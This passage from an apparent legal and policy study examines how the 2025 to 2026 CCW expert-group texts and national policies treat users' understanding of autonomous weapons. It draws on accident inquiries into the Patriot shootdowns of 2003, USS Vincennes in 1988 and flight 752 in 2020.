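| III.7B | Effects that people can adequately anticipate and control | "should" | "those responsible for their use" |
| IV.4 | An understanding of capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, through testing, guidance and training | "should" | Names nobody, though commanders and operators receive the training |
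| V.3 | Understandable interfaces, instructions and training | "should" | Personnel |

The prohibition in III.2 is the strongest of the four. Read narrowly, it tests only predictability, because it permits a weapon as long as somebody can anticipate the effects. The engineers in the invented example could forecast four wrong selections at dusk, so III.2 would not prohibit an attack by an operator who knew only that the munition had "90% detection". The rules on distinction and proportionality, which the draft repeats in III.5, might well prohibit the attack for other reasons.

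Two phrases in the clause support a wider reading. It applies "in the circumstances of their use", which usually only the users know. It also refers to what international humanitarian law already requires, so only a state that accepts the ICRC's account of existing law will find a duty to understand in III.2.

III.7B says that the people responsible for using the weapon must be able to anticipate its effects. It suggests achieving this by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. A state could follow this advice without teaching its crews anything, by restricting the mission so tightly that even a poorly informed crew could foresee the result.

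IV.4 is the only clause about understanding the weapon itself. Under it, states should ensure that the weapon's capabilities and limitations, and its anticipated effects "in different circumstances", "are understood by" testing, including realistic simulations, and by guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command. Because "by" introduces methods rather than people, the clause does not specify who must understand the weapon. Testing informs engineers, and only training passes their knowledge to the crew, so a state that tested thoroughly but trained badly could claim that somebody understood the weapon. The required knowledge is otherwise close to functional understanding. It would include poor sensor performance at dusk but not the internal workings of a neural network.

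Under V.3, states should provide understandable interfaces, guidance, and training in "the capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions" in the circumstances where they expect to use the weapon. The stated purposes are to promote human responsibility and accountability and to reduce the risk of unintended strikes. The first purpose is a reason to require understanding that has little to do with accuracy, because it is hard to hold an operator accountable for an error that the display concealed. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign coalition, welcomed this clause in its statement to the group.

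Three further clauses would help users keep their knowledge current and apply it. III.7C advises states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. IV.2 advises a review when a modification significantly affects the weapon's target selection or intended effects. IV.6 concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should raise doubt. An operator may know that the munition confuses vehicles in low light and still accept its choice of target.

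### What "should" means for a duty to understand

Treaties use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. The opening words of part IV weaken the recommendation further by introducing its measures as things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". The text thus treats ensuring that people understand a weapon as going beyond what the law requires. By contrast, the ICRC holds that existing law already forbids an attack by a user who does not sufficiently understand the weapon's effects. In *Box IV*, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" because the coalition wanted the measures in part IV to become binding.

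Suppose states had adopted the December draft word for word as a treaty, and an armed force then launched the hypothetical munition at dusk without telling the crew about its errors in poor light. If it struck a bus, the crew's ignorance would not itself be a violation. An investigator would have to prove a breach of distinction, proportionality or precautions, as she would today. The recommendation might help her a little, because the rule on precautions depends on what was feasible, and a state would struggle to call a measure impracticable after recommending it to others.

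This wording might equally help the defence. If states list understanding among the things they do beyond their obligations, a lawyer can argue that they have agreed existing law does not require it. For anyone who thinks the ICRC is right about existing law, a treaty with this wording could be worse than no treaty.

There are still decent reasons to use "should". A commander must be able to tell before launch whether a prohibition applies, but understanding is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed way to measure it. A recommendation lets states record good practice on displays and training without setting a minimum level of understanding, though a state that ignores it breaks no rule.

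III.8 narrows the gap slightly by providing that states "must" take account of the recommended measures as well as the prohibitions when they design, develop and use the weapons. Read literally, this clause requires a state to consider whether its crews understand a weapon, but not to do anything about it.

### "Predictable", "explainable" and "traceable"

The December draft does not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" or "traceable". In den Bosch told observers, such as civil society groups, about the latest changes to the text in an online consultation in January, as Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. By the group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the draft had these terms in a new subparagraph, 40C, after the subparagraphs on testing and training.

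States debated it on 2 September. Speech recognition software produced the transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The UN warns that such transcripts are not official records. They garble names and technical terms, so they are more reliable for what each delegation wanted than for its exact words.

Mexico welcomed the new terms as the foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. It also wanted realistic simulations, so that tests would reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Peru stressed that people must fully understand what the systems can and cannot do. To that end, it wanted to keep the requirements of predictability and reliability and to mention traceability and explainability, because it regarded all four as key to complying with the law.

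Ukraine made a more military argument: anyone responsible for using a weapon must want it to be reliable and predictable, so the subparagraph was common sense. This is a good argument for predictability but a weaker one for explainability, since a commander may be content with a weapon that works every time for reasons nobody can give. Ukraine also wanted "must" in place of "should" in the paragraphs on bias, one of which dealt with automation bias, because it regards reducing bias as part of the precautions the law already requires. If a state has a legal duty to counter an operator's tendency to trust a machine too much, that duty could easily be extended to telling the operator when the machine is likely to be wrong, but Ukraine did not argue for this.

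Australia was willing to accept the subparagraph but saw a difficulty in using terms that have separate technical meanings. It thought a system needed to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects lawful, so it supported a qualifier such as "adequately". Singapore and Japan backed the same change, which France had also proposed. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking how much predictability and reliability the text required.

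An unqualified requirement would have been unworkable because every image classifier makes some errors that nobody predicted. The qualifier still seems to weaken the requirement, and some of its supporters may have wanted that. Australia's version also tied the standard to the purpose of supporting the judgement of the people who use the weapon, so the required level would vary with the use, as it does in Holland Michel's study.

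The United Kingdom asked to insert "sufficiently" before "predictable" and to add a sentence requiring that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to those who make decisions about its development and use. The other proposals did not specify to whom a system must be explainable. The UK's sentence covers two quite different groups, however, and an explanation that satisfies a developer, such as a chart of which pixels influenced an output, may be useless to an operator.

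The UK also objected to "traceable". It said delegates might take the word to mean tracing a strike back to an accountable person, whereas specialists use it to mean reconstructing a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs. It thought "explainable" alone would be clearer. Dropping "traceable" would have had a drawback, since a record of what a weapon did helps an investigator even if nobody can explain why the weapon did it.

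Because states disagreed about what the labels meant, Utrecht University, an observer that also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed relying on passages elsewhere in the draft that expressed the ideas. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covered predictability, and the paragraphs on testing and biased data covered reliability. The call for people to understand the weapon's expected use and effects covered explainability, as did the paragraph on interfaces and training. The draft barely addressed traceability, so Utrecht suggested a sentence recommending that states keep records such as operational logs.

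The proposal to drop the labels was sensible drafting, but the substitutes differ in force. Without the labels, a prohibition would still cover predictability, but only recommendations would cover explainability. A state that accepted the proposal would lose little on the engineering side, but users' understanding would depend on voluntary measures.

### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

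The next morning in den Bosch circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations' transcript for 3 September, he had amended the paragraph on understanding because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The new wording would ensure only that the weapon's use and effects "can be understood". Some delegations objected that the disputed terms were not agreed terms in international humanitarian law, but he kept them, with added clarifications, because many others attached great importance to them.

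He presented the change from "are" to "can be" as small, but it makes a large difference to the crew. Under the December wording, an armed force that had the dusk figures in a test report but never distributed them could hardly claim that the weapon's limitations "are understood" in the chain of command. Under the September wording it has a fair defence, because anyone who read the report could understand them. The standard now describes the weapon and its documentation, which moves it back towards predictability.

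In den Bosch had a point about the difficulty, because no state can guarantee what a soldier understands. People forget briefings and misread figures. Law usually handles this by requiring effort, and the drafters could have written that states should take all feasible steps to make sure that users understand. That wording would have met his objection and still mentioned the user.

Most delegations that spoke were ready to accept the revised draft. Switzerland called it the minimum substantive basis for going further and asked others not to dilute it. The United States wanted to check that everything the text presented as a legal principle was correct in law and that anything else was clearly marked. For any government that does not share the ICRC's view, a separate duty to understand is not a legal principle and would need to be marked that way.

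In a formal statement on the last afternoon, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It added that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". It read every "must" in the text as reflecting only duties that a state already has. On that reading, a "must" based solely on Additional Protocol I would not bind Türkiye, which is not a party to it. Türkiye also opposed treating the text as a step towards a binding instrument.

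Türkiye's examples of paragraphs that used "must" included those on legal reviews and on the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate. The paragraph on understanding does not seem to be among the examples, as far as one can follow the numbering between drafts, but Türkiye did not claim that its list was complete.

### The report that the group adopted

In den Bosch then proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that formally keeps a meeting on the same day after midnight, and the parties went into a closed room at half past seven. He therefore dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the result as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Reuters' *States reach agreement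 at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding and that Washington had sought flexibility in it, including on the exercise of human judgement.

Human Rights Watch reported that the final version contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, the terms states had argued over on Wednesday. States also removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening widely supported provisions.

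The report kept the reference to understanding. When in den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, he described a broad range of measures to reduce risk. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said these rest on "a requirement that the use and anticipated effects" of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". He called it a requirement, but it appears in a non-binding text and in its weaker form.

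The removal of references to design matters for users because an operator's ability to tell when a classifier is operating outside the conditions it can handle depends largely on what the designers chose to display. The December draft at least obliged states to take its measures into account at the design stage.

Several delegations at the preparatory meeting regretted omissions from the text. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of last-minute changes by a few delegations, some of them fundamental. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and insisted that the elements could not be interpreted in a way that conflicts with existing obligations. That position on interpretation would answer the argument that a recommendation proves no duty exists, although Panama spoke only for itself.

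France was satisfied with the report as a foundation but said it left out legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's power to change its own mission parameters, the technical characteristics of testing, and the practical side of accountability. Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the last afternoon, so the limit on self-modification was probably removed during the final evening. This may be the most serious omission for weapons with learned components, because a crew trained on last month's version of a classifier may misunderstand how the current version behaves.

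### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts could only make recommendations. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November, had to decide what came next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, as Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and it failed to win consensus.

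The parties agreed on a two-year mandate. According to Anews, the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words. It also reported that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the UN framework, where one country could not block the result.

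To create a separate duty to understand by 2028, states would therefore have to make the instrument binding and move understanding from the recommendations to the obligations. A binding protocol could easily repeat the September wording and add no such duty.

### National and alliance policies

Armed forces take their more specific instructions from defence ministries and alliances. Four sources matter most. The first is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Sari (2026), a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, cites the version of 25 January 2023. The second is guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, which published five ethical principles for military AI in 2022, with understanding and reliability as separate items, and issued instructions for applying them in 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The third is the six principles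 of responsible use that NATO's members adopted in 2021. The fourth is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative of 2023 that dozens of states have endorsed.

| Text | Law or policy | On users' understanding | On predictable or reliable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality, precautions | Law | No express rule; the ICRC infers a duty | No express rule; an attacker must judge expected effects |
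| Expert group's report, September 2026 | Non-binding text | Use and effects "can be understood" | The terms are absent |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy, binding within the department | Interfaces that trained operators readily understand; training in capabilities and limitations | Tests that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions |
| UK principles and JSP 936 | Government policy and internal instructions | Relevant people must appropriately understand systems and their outputs | Systems must be demonstrably reliable |
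| NATO principles | Political commitment | Applications should be appropriately understandable | Testing within well-defined uses |
| Political Declaration | Political commitment | Training for personnel who use or approve the use of a system | Testing within well-defined uses |

All four policies treat the user's understanding and the system's performance as separate matters, a distinction the experts in Geneva could not agree to make explicitly. The American directive makes it most concretely. It requires tests of whether the weapon functions as anticipated and, separately, training that teaches operators and commanders how the weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are. A weapon could pass the tests and still not meet the training requirement.

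The United States thus asks its own forces for much of what the December draft recommended to everyone. Its resistance in Geneva looks more like an objection to outside legal standards than a rejection of the recommendations themselves. The department can revise its directive at any time, and the directive lets a senior official waive the special review of new autonomous weapons when the military need is urgent. Neither other states nor the victims of an attack can bring a claim for a breach of the directive.

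The British principle resembles the UK's proposal in Geneva, since both concern explaining a system to the people who make decisions about it. How much a person needs to understand depends on their role, so a commander who picks the area needs different knowledge from the technician who maintains the munition. JSP 936 turns the principle into instructions for the people who buy, build and use military AI. These instructions are binding inside the ministry, but Parliament did not enact them. By contrast, the UK has a treaty duty under Additional Protocol I to conduct legal reviews of weapons. The United States never joined that protocol and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

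NATO's wording is the least helpful to an operator, because it treats understandability as a quality of the application and doesn't mention who must understand it. The Political Declaration is clearer, stating that people who use a military AI system, or approve its use, should be trained well enough to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make judgements that fit the context and resist automation bias. This is closer to a separate requirement of user understanding than anything the Geneva group adopted, and it includes commanders as well as operators. It also applies to all military AI, including programs that only recommend targets. But it again uses "should", and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

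## Accident reports and studies of weapons in service

The standard in the text that states adopted in September 2026 is only that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood". Some of the best evidence of whether crews do understand their weapons comes from accident inquiries, in which investigators compare what the equipment recorded with what its operators believed. Three cases are especially useful. American missile crews in Iraq in 2003 did not know how loosely their system defined a threat. In 1988 the crew of a US warship in the Persian Gulf reported the opposite of what their own consoles showed. A missile crew near Tehran in 2020 did not know that their vehicle was no longer correctly aligned to north.

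### Patriot and the Tornado, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that uses a radar, a control van and several launchers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. In the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but that crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

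Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew fired at what their screen showed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

Patriot's computer classifies an object by its flight path and other features, including whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query from the ground unit. Equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically with a code. The programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, which made them very broad. The Tornado met them when it began its descent, because its IFF equipment had failed and it did not reply. The inquiry board concluded that the criteria should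 have been much tighter and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement and were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. The board estimated that they had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change. A crew who knew that a silent aircraft in a descent could meet the criteria would have had a reason to wait.

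Better knowledge of the criteria might not have prevented the shootdown. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the routes assigned to returning aircraft and the failed IFF equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's crew did not understand their situation either. The most likely fault was a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and a crew who think their IFF is working will not follow the procedures for flying without it.

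Engineers could have predicted this kind of mistake, and to some extent had. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, examined the 2003 shootdowns at the request of the general who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss. His later paper, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), reviewed the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators. He found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the information never reached crew training or operating procedures. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

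Hawley adds that the Army had assumed operators would compensate for the known classification errors, but nobody had tested that assumption. Failing to pass on the test results would be inconsistent with the December 2025 wording, but not with the wording that states adopted.

### A low error rate and a high share of wrong shots

Even if a crew had received the test results, it might have found them reassuring. The hypothetical munition encountered 25 civilian vehicles for every military one at dusk, and Patriot crews faced a far greater imbalance between friendly aircraft and enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, and summarized the ratio as 4,000 friendly to one enemy.

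Patriot units fired in eleven engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. Those two made up 18% of the engagements but only about one sortie in 20,000. The error rate for aircraft that passed within a battery's view must have been higher, since many sorties presumably went nowhere near one. Even so, a crew told that the system misjudged one flight in several thousand would probably have called it reliable. To see the danger, they needed to know how rare real targets would be, as well as how often the system misidentified aircraft.

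The Board also noted that the IFF mode meant to protect friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. It was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

### Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired again. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, explains how this precaution contributed to another death. Batteries left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires at ballistic missiles unless an operator stops it, but put their launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

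Patriot then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The battalion officer directing the battle ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor, which searches for its target with its own seeker as it closes in, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

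Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Either way, he did not know the weapon's state at that moment, and ignorance of Patriot's general rules would not explain the order. The combination of automatic mode and the standby setting was also new, and crews had learned the two as separate features. Together they made a routine command the last human act before the launch.

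The sources disagree slightly about the target. The Defense Science Board wrote that the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. In his later account, there was a false track and the aircraft happened to be nearby. If that account is right, knowing how Patriot classifies aircraft would not have helped. An engineer could have predicted the automatic launch from the design, but might not have foreseen the interference.

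### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with some 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links the radar to computers, displays and missiles, recorded the whole engagement on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those tapes with the crew's testimony.

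| | What the ship's system recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet at impact | A descent, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 383 knots at impact | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Only Mode III, which civil aircraft use | Also a Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centreline | Off the usual route and moving into an attack position |

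The F-14 identification had a technical origin. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF display did not automatically follow a selected track, so it kept reading replies from the area around the airfield, which military aircraft also used. Atmospheric conditions carried signals unusually far, and the investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably produced the Mode II code. The operator announced an F-14, and the aircraft remained identified as one although the code never reappeared.

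This error resembles the Patriot crew's, because the operator apparently did not know, or had forgotten, how his equipment worked. The chief investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recommended looking for a way to make the display follow the selected track. He also asked for a review of how the Navy trained its IFF operators.

The altitude reports are harder to explain. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the operator who coordinated air track information began announcing that it was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. Two medical specialists who reviewed the crew's evidence suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced of one story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Fogarty also thought that the operator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling from 15 miles to 9.

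The officer who advised the captain on air threats accepted these reports without checking the console in front of him. Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and did not normally use such a console. The large screens he relied on could not show live altitude, and he had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes. Another officer on Vincennes correctly saw that the aircraft was slowly rising and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides correctly judged that it was not a threat.

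The airliner's track first carried the number 4474, which the ship's system later changed to 4131. The investigators' timeline shows that an operator called up the old number for five seconds. By then it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported for the airliner. The investigators found this coincidence but did not pursue it. They ruled out a mix-up of tracks over the data link between ships, because no two aircraft had shared a number, but an operator could have looked up the wrong number without any such fault. The timeline is not enough to establish that the reported speed came from this lookup.

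American commanders disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this report alone was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty believed that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

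According to all three, Aegis had worked. Engineers could have forecast everything it did, including the behaviour of the IFF display, but not that a trained crew would read the aircraft's climb as a dive. The Navy had rated the ship at its highest state of readiness when it left for the Gulf, so the case is hard to reconcile with the view that requiring operators to understand the weapon would prevent such errors. Most of the crew's mistakes were about the aircraft rather than Aegis. Knowing more about how Aegis worked would probably have helped them correct the F-14 label but not the altitude error.

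### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had launched missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences expected retaliation. In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation investigators traced the shootdown to a chain of errors that began when the crew moved their Tor, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles, and did not realign it.

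A mobile launcher's computer needs a correct north reference to turn the direction of a radar echo into a compass bearing. After this launcher was moved, its north reference was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport on a normal route, but on the operator's screen it appeared to be approaching from a different direction. He tried to report the target to his command post, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the permission his procedures required.

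The misalignment was hard to notice because it turned the whole picture by the same angle. Distances, speeds and altitudes were still right, and objects kept their positions relative to one another, so nothing on the screen would have looked inconsistent to an operator in the vehicle before dawn. The operator could find the error only with an outside reference, such as a landmark, a neighbouring unit's bearing, or an airliner known to have just left the airport. Losing contact with the command post removed one of these references.

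Nothing suggests that the crew were ignorant of the Tor's rules. Realignment after a move is routine, and the operator could have known the procedure well. But he did not know that his vehicle had not been realigned that morning. An engineer told of the misalignment could have calculated exactly where the airliner would appear on the screen, but only the crew were in a position to discover the misalignment.

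This account is less secure than the other two. Iran investigated its own shooting down of the aircraft, and its civil investigators depended on the armed forces for information about the battery. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents in the attack, published its own forensic review in June 2021 and rejected the Iranian explanation as incomplete. The misalignment may have occurred, but it would not by itself explain why a crew with so little information was free to fire.

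### Three kinds of missing knowledge

The three inquiries cover four shootdowns, because Patriot crews made two different errors.

| Shootdown | What was missing | Could engineers have forecast what the weapon did? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Knowledge of the weapon's rules | Yes, as a type of error that tests had already shown |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Knowledge of the weapon's current state | The automatic launch, yes; the false track, perhaps not |
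| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A correct reading of the display, and knowledge of how the IFF display worked | Yes, though not how the crew would read it |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Knowledge of the weapon's current state | Yes, if they had known it was misaligned |

In every case, someone with the design documents could have explained what the equipment would do. An engineer could have told the crew what would happen if a Tornado with failed IFF descended towards the battery, though no engineer could have predicted that one would do so that night. More testing would therefore have added little, except perhaps on radar interference. The cases support the claim that a weapon can be predictable without its users understanding it.

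These reports and studies also show that "understanding" covers several things that a legal text would have to treat differently. An armed force can teach a weapon's rules months before a battle, but users have to learn from a display or a check at the time which mode a launcher is in, or whether a vehicle has been moved since somebody last set its north reference. The December 2025 draft came nearest to covering this by recommending understandable interfaces. A person who knows both the rules and the weapon's current state can still make a misreading like the one on Vincennes, so training and status displays cannot fully prevent such errors.

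### Hawley on Patriot crews

Accident reports cover a few minutes, whereas Hawley followed Patriot for more than 35 years and wanted to know why its crews knew so little. Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, described the problem to the laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought the causes went back decades.

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that operated at the edge of space, where it was unlikely to encounter an airliner. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because ballistic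 missiles arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in the system after the war.

According to Hawley, Patriot crews became less experienced and received less training while software upgrades made their job harder. Operators who had once controlled each engagement now supervised a machine that did so, but their training still consisted of drills. Hawley quotes the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns, which called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who control Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had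 atrophied.

A 2006 Army test let Hawley's group see whether the Army had learned the lesson. The test covered a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq, and a new command post that brought more people into the decision to fire. Crews completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and in Hawley's judgement simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, or the conditions that lead to them, occurred "all-too-frequently". Changing the software had not been enough, and the Army then changed its training. The section on studies of training describes those changes and compares the Army's methods with the Navy's for Aegis.

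Hawley's most general conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever human control the rules require. The crew has no basis for disagreeing with the machine. This is a strong argument for requiring understanding. Yet he also doubts that even well-trained people can supervise such systems reliably, because they must stay alert for long periods and grasp the broad situation at short notice. If he is right, a state could fulfil a duty to make its crews understand Patriot and still have crews who fail to supervise it reliably.

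He gives the time for the decision to fire on the Tornado as less than ten seconds, while the British board gives about one minute. They may have been timing different things, such as the period after the computer recommended firing and the whole period after the track appeared. The difference matters for any proposed remedy, because a crew who know the weapon's weak points can question a classification in a minute, but in ten seconds they can do little except follow a rule chosen beforehand.

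### Air defence systems and loitering munitions

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, asked whether Patriot's problems are typical. Their *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) surveys air defence systems with automated and autonomous features from a number of countries and examines several shootdowns, including those of 1988, 2003 and 2020. They argue that as automation was added, operators kept the formal power to decide but were left with a small role in practice. They also argue that armed forces, by accepting this one upgrade at a time, set a low standard for what counts as human control without ever debating it.

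"Meaning-less Human Control" (Bode and Watts, 2021) names three conditions for a human decision to be meaningful. Operators need a functional understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, an understanding of the situation around them, and the capacity to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado met none of these conditions. The crew of the Vincennes met the third, but they disregarded the machine's data when it was right, so the capacity to question helps only if operators can tell when to use it.

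In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts examined weapons that search for targets as they fly. Manufacturers generally say that a human operator approves each strike, but many of these weapons have features that could let them find and attack targets on their own, and outsiders can rarely tell which mode a force has used. Bode and Watts were also concerned that the use of these munitions was spreading from attacks on radars and vehicles to attacks on people and in towns. A Patriot missile crew has a fixed position, a radar picture and a headquarters to consult, whereas the operator of a loitering munition may have a video image that breaks up as the drone descends, and no one to ask.

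Both studies rely largely on open sources, such as manufacturers' descriptions, military publications and press accounts. These are good evidence of what the weapons can do and of the role that armies claim for their operators, but they contain much less about what any particular operator understood. Hawley had access to real crews, so his work is better evidence on that question, even though he studied only one system.

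### How far this evidence reaches

Investigators know the outcome, and a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one signal among dozens at the time. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this a clear case of hindsight bias. His own diagnosis is less open to the same charge, because he had described the dangers of trusting automated air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper. But he had predicted only the general pattern, and many general warnings about weapons never come true.

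Crew members' memories can also be wrong, so an inquiry that relies on interviews alone can easily misjudge what they knew. Several people on Vincennes sincerely recalled the airliner at about 7,000 to 8,000 feet. When investigators checked one recollection of 7,800 feet against the tapes, it matched the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck. Without the tapes, they would have had several witnesses who agreed on a descent that never took place.

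The cases are few, and all ended badly. Patriot crews with the same training engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Nobody investigated how well those crews understood the system. They may have understood it no better than the crew that hit the Tornado. If so, poor understanding usually does no visible harm, and comparing failures with successes might show a weaker link between poor understanding and failure than the accidents suggest.

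Governments also withhold much of the material. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and so are the Army inquiries that Hawley quotes. The published version of the Vincennes report has many deletions, including most of the rules of engagement. Allies can also have trouble sharing data. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee attributes the delay in publishing the Tornado findings partly to the difficulty of getting technical data from the United States in a format that British systems could read.

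Most of these weapons were not autonomous, in the sense used here, when they fired. A person launched the missiles that hit the Tornado, flight 655 and flight 752. Only the F/A-18 was shot down by a weapon that selected its target and fired without a further human decision about that target. The cases are therefore mainly evidence about people approving or rejecting a machine's suggestion, which should be easier than predicting, before activation, everything a weapon might strike.

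The weapons in all four shootdowns ran on hand-written rules, with no learned components. The board investigating the Tornado could therefore compare the aircraft's flight with the written criteria, conclude that they were too broad, and recommend a change in crew training. If a drone guided by machine vision, like those Ukraine and Russia now fly against each other, struck an ambulance, investigators would have no such criteria to read. They would need the exact version of the model and the images the drone had seen, though the drone would normally have destroyed itself. With both, they could rerun the model and confirm the mistake, but they might still not know which feature of the ambulance had caused it or what to tell the next crew to avoid.

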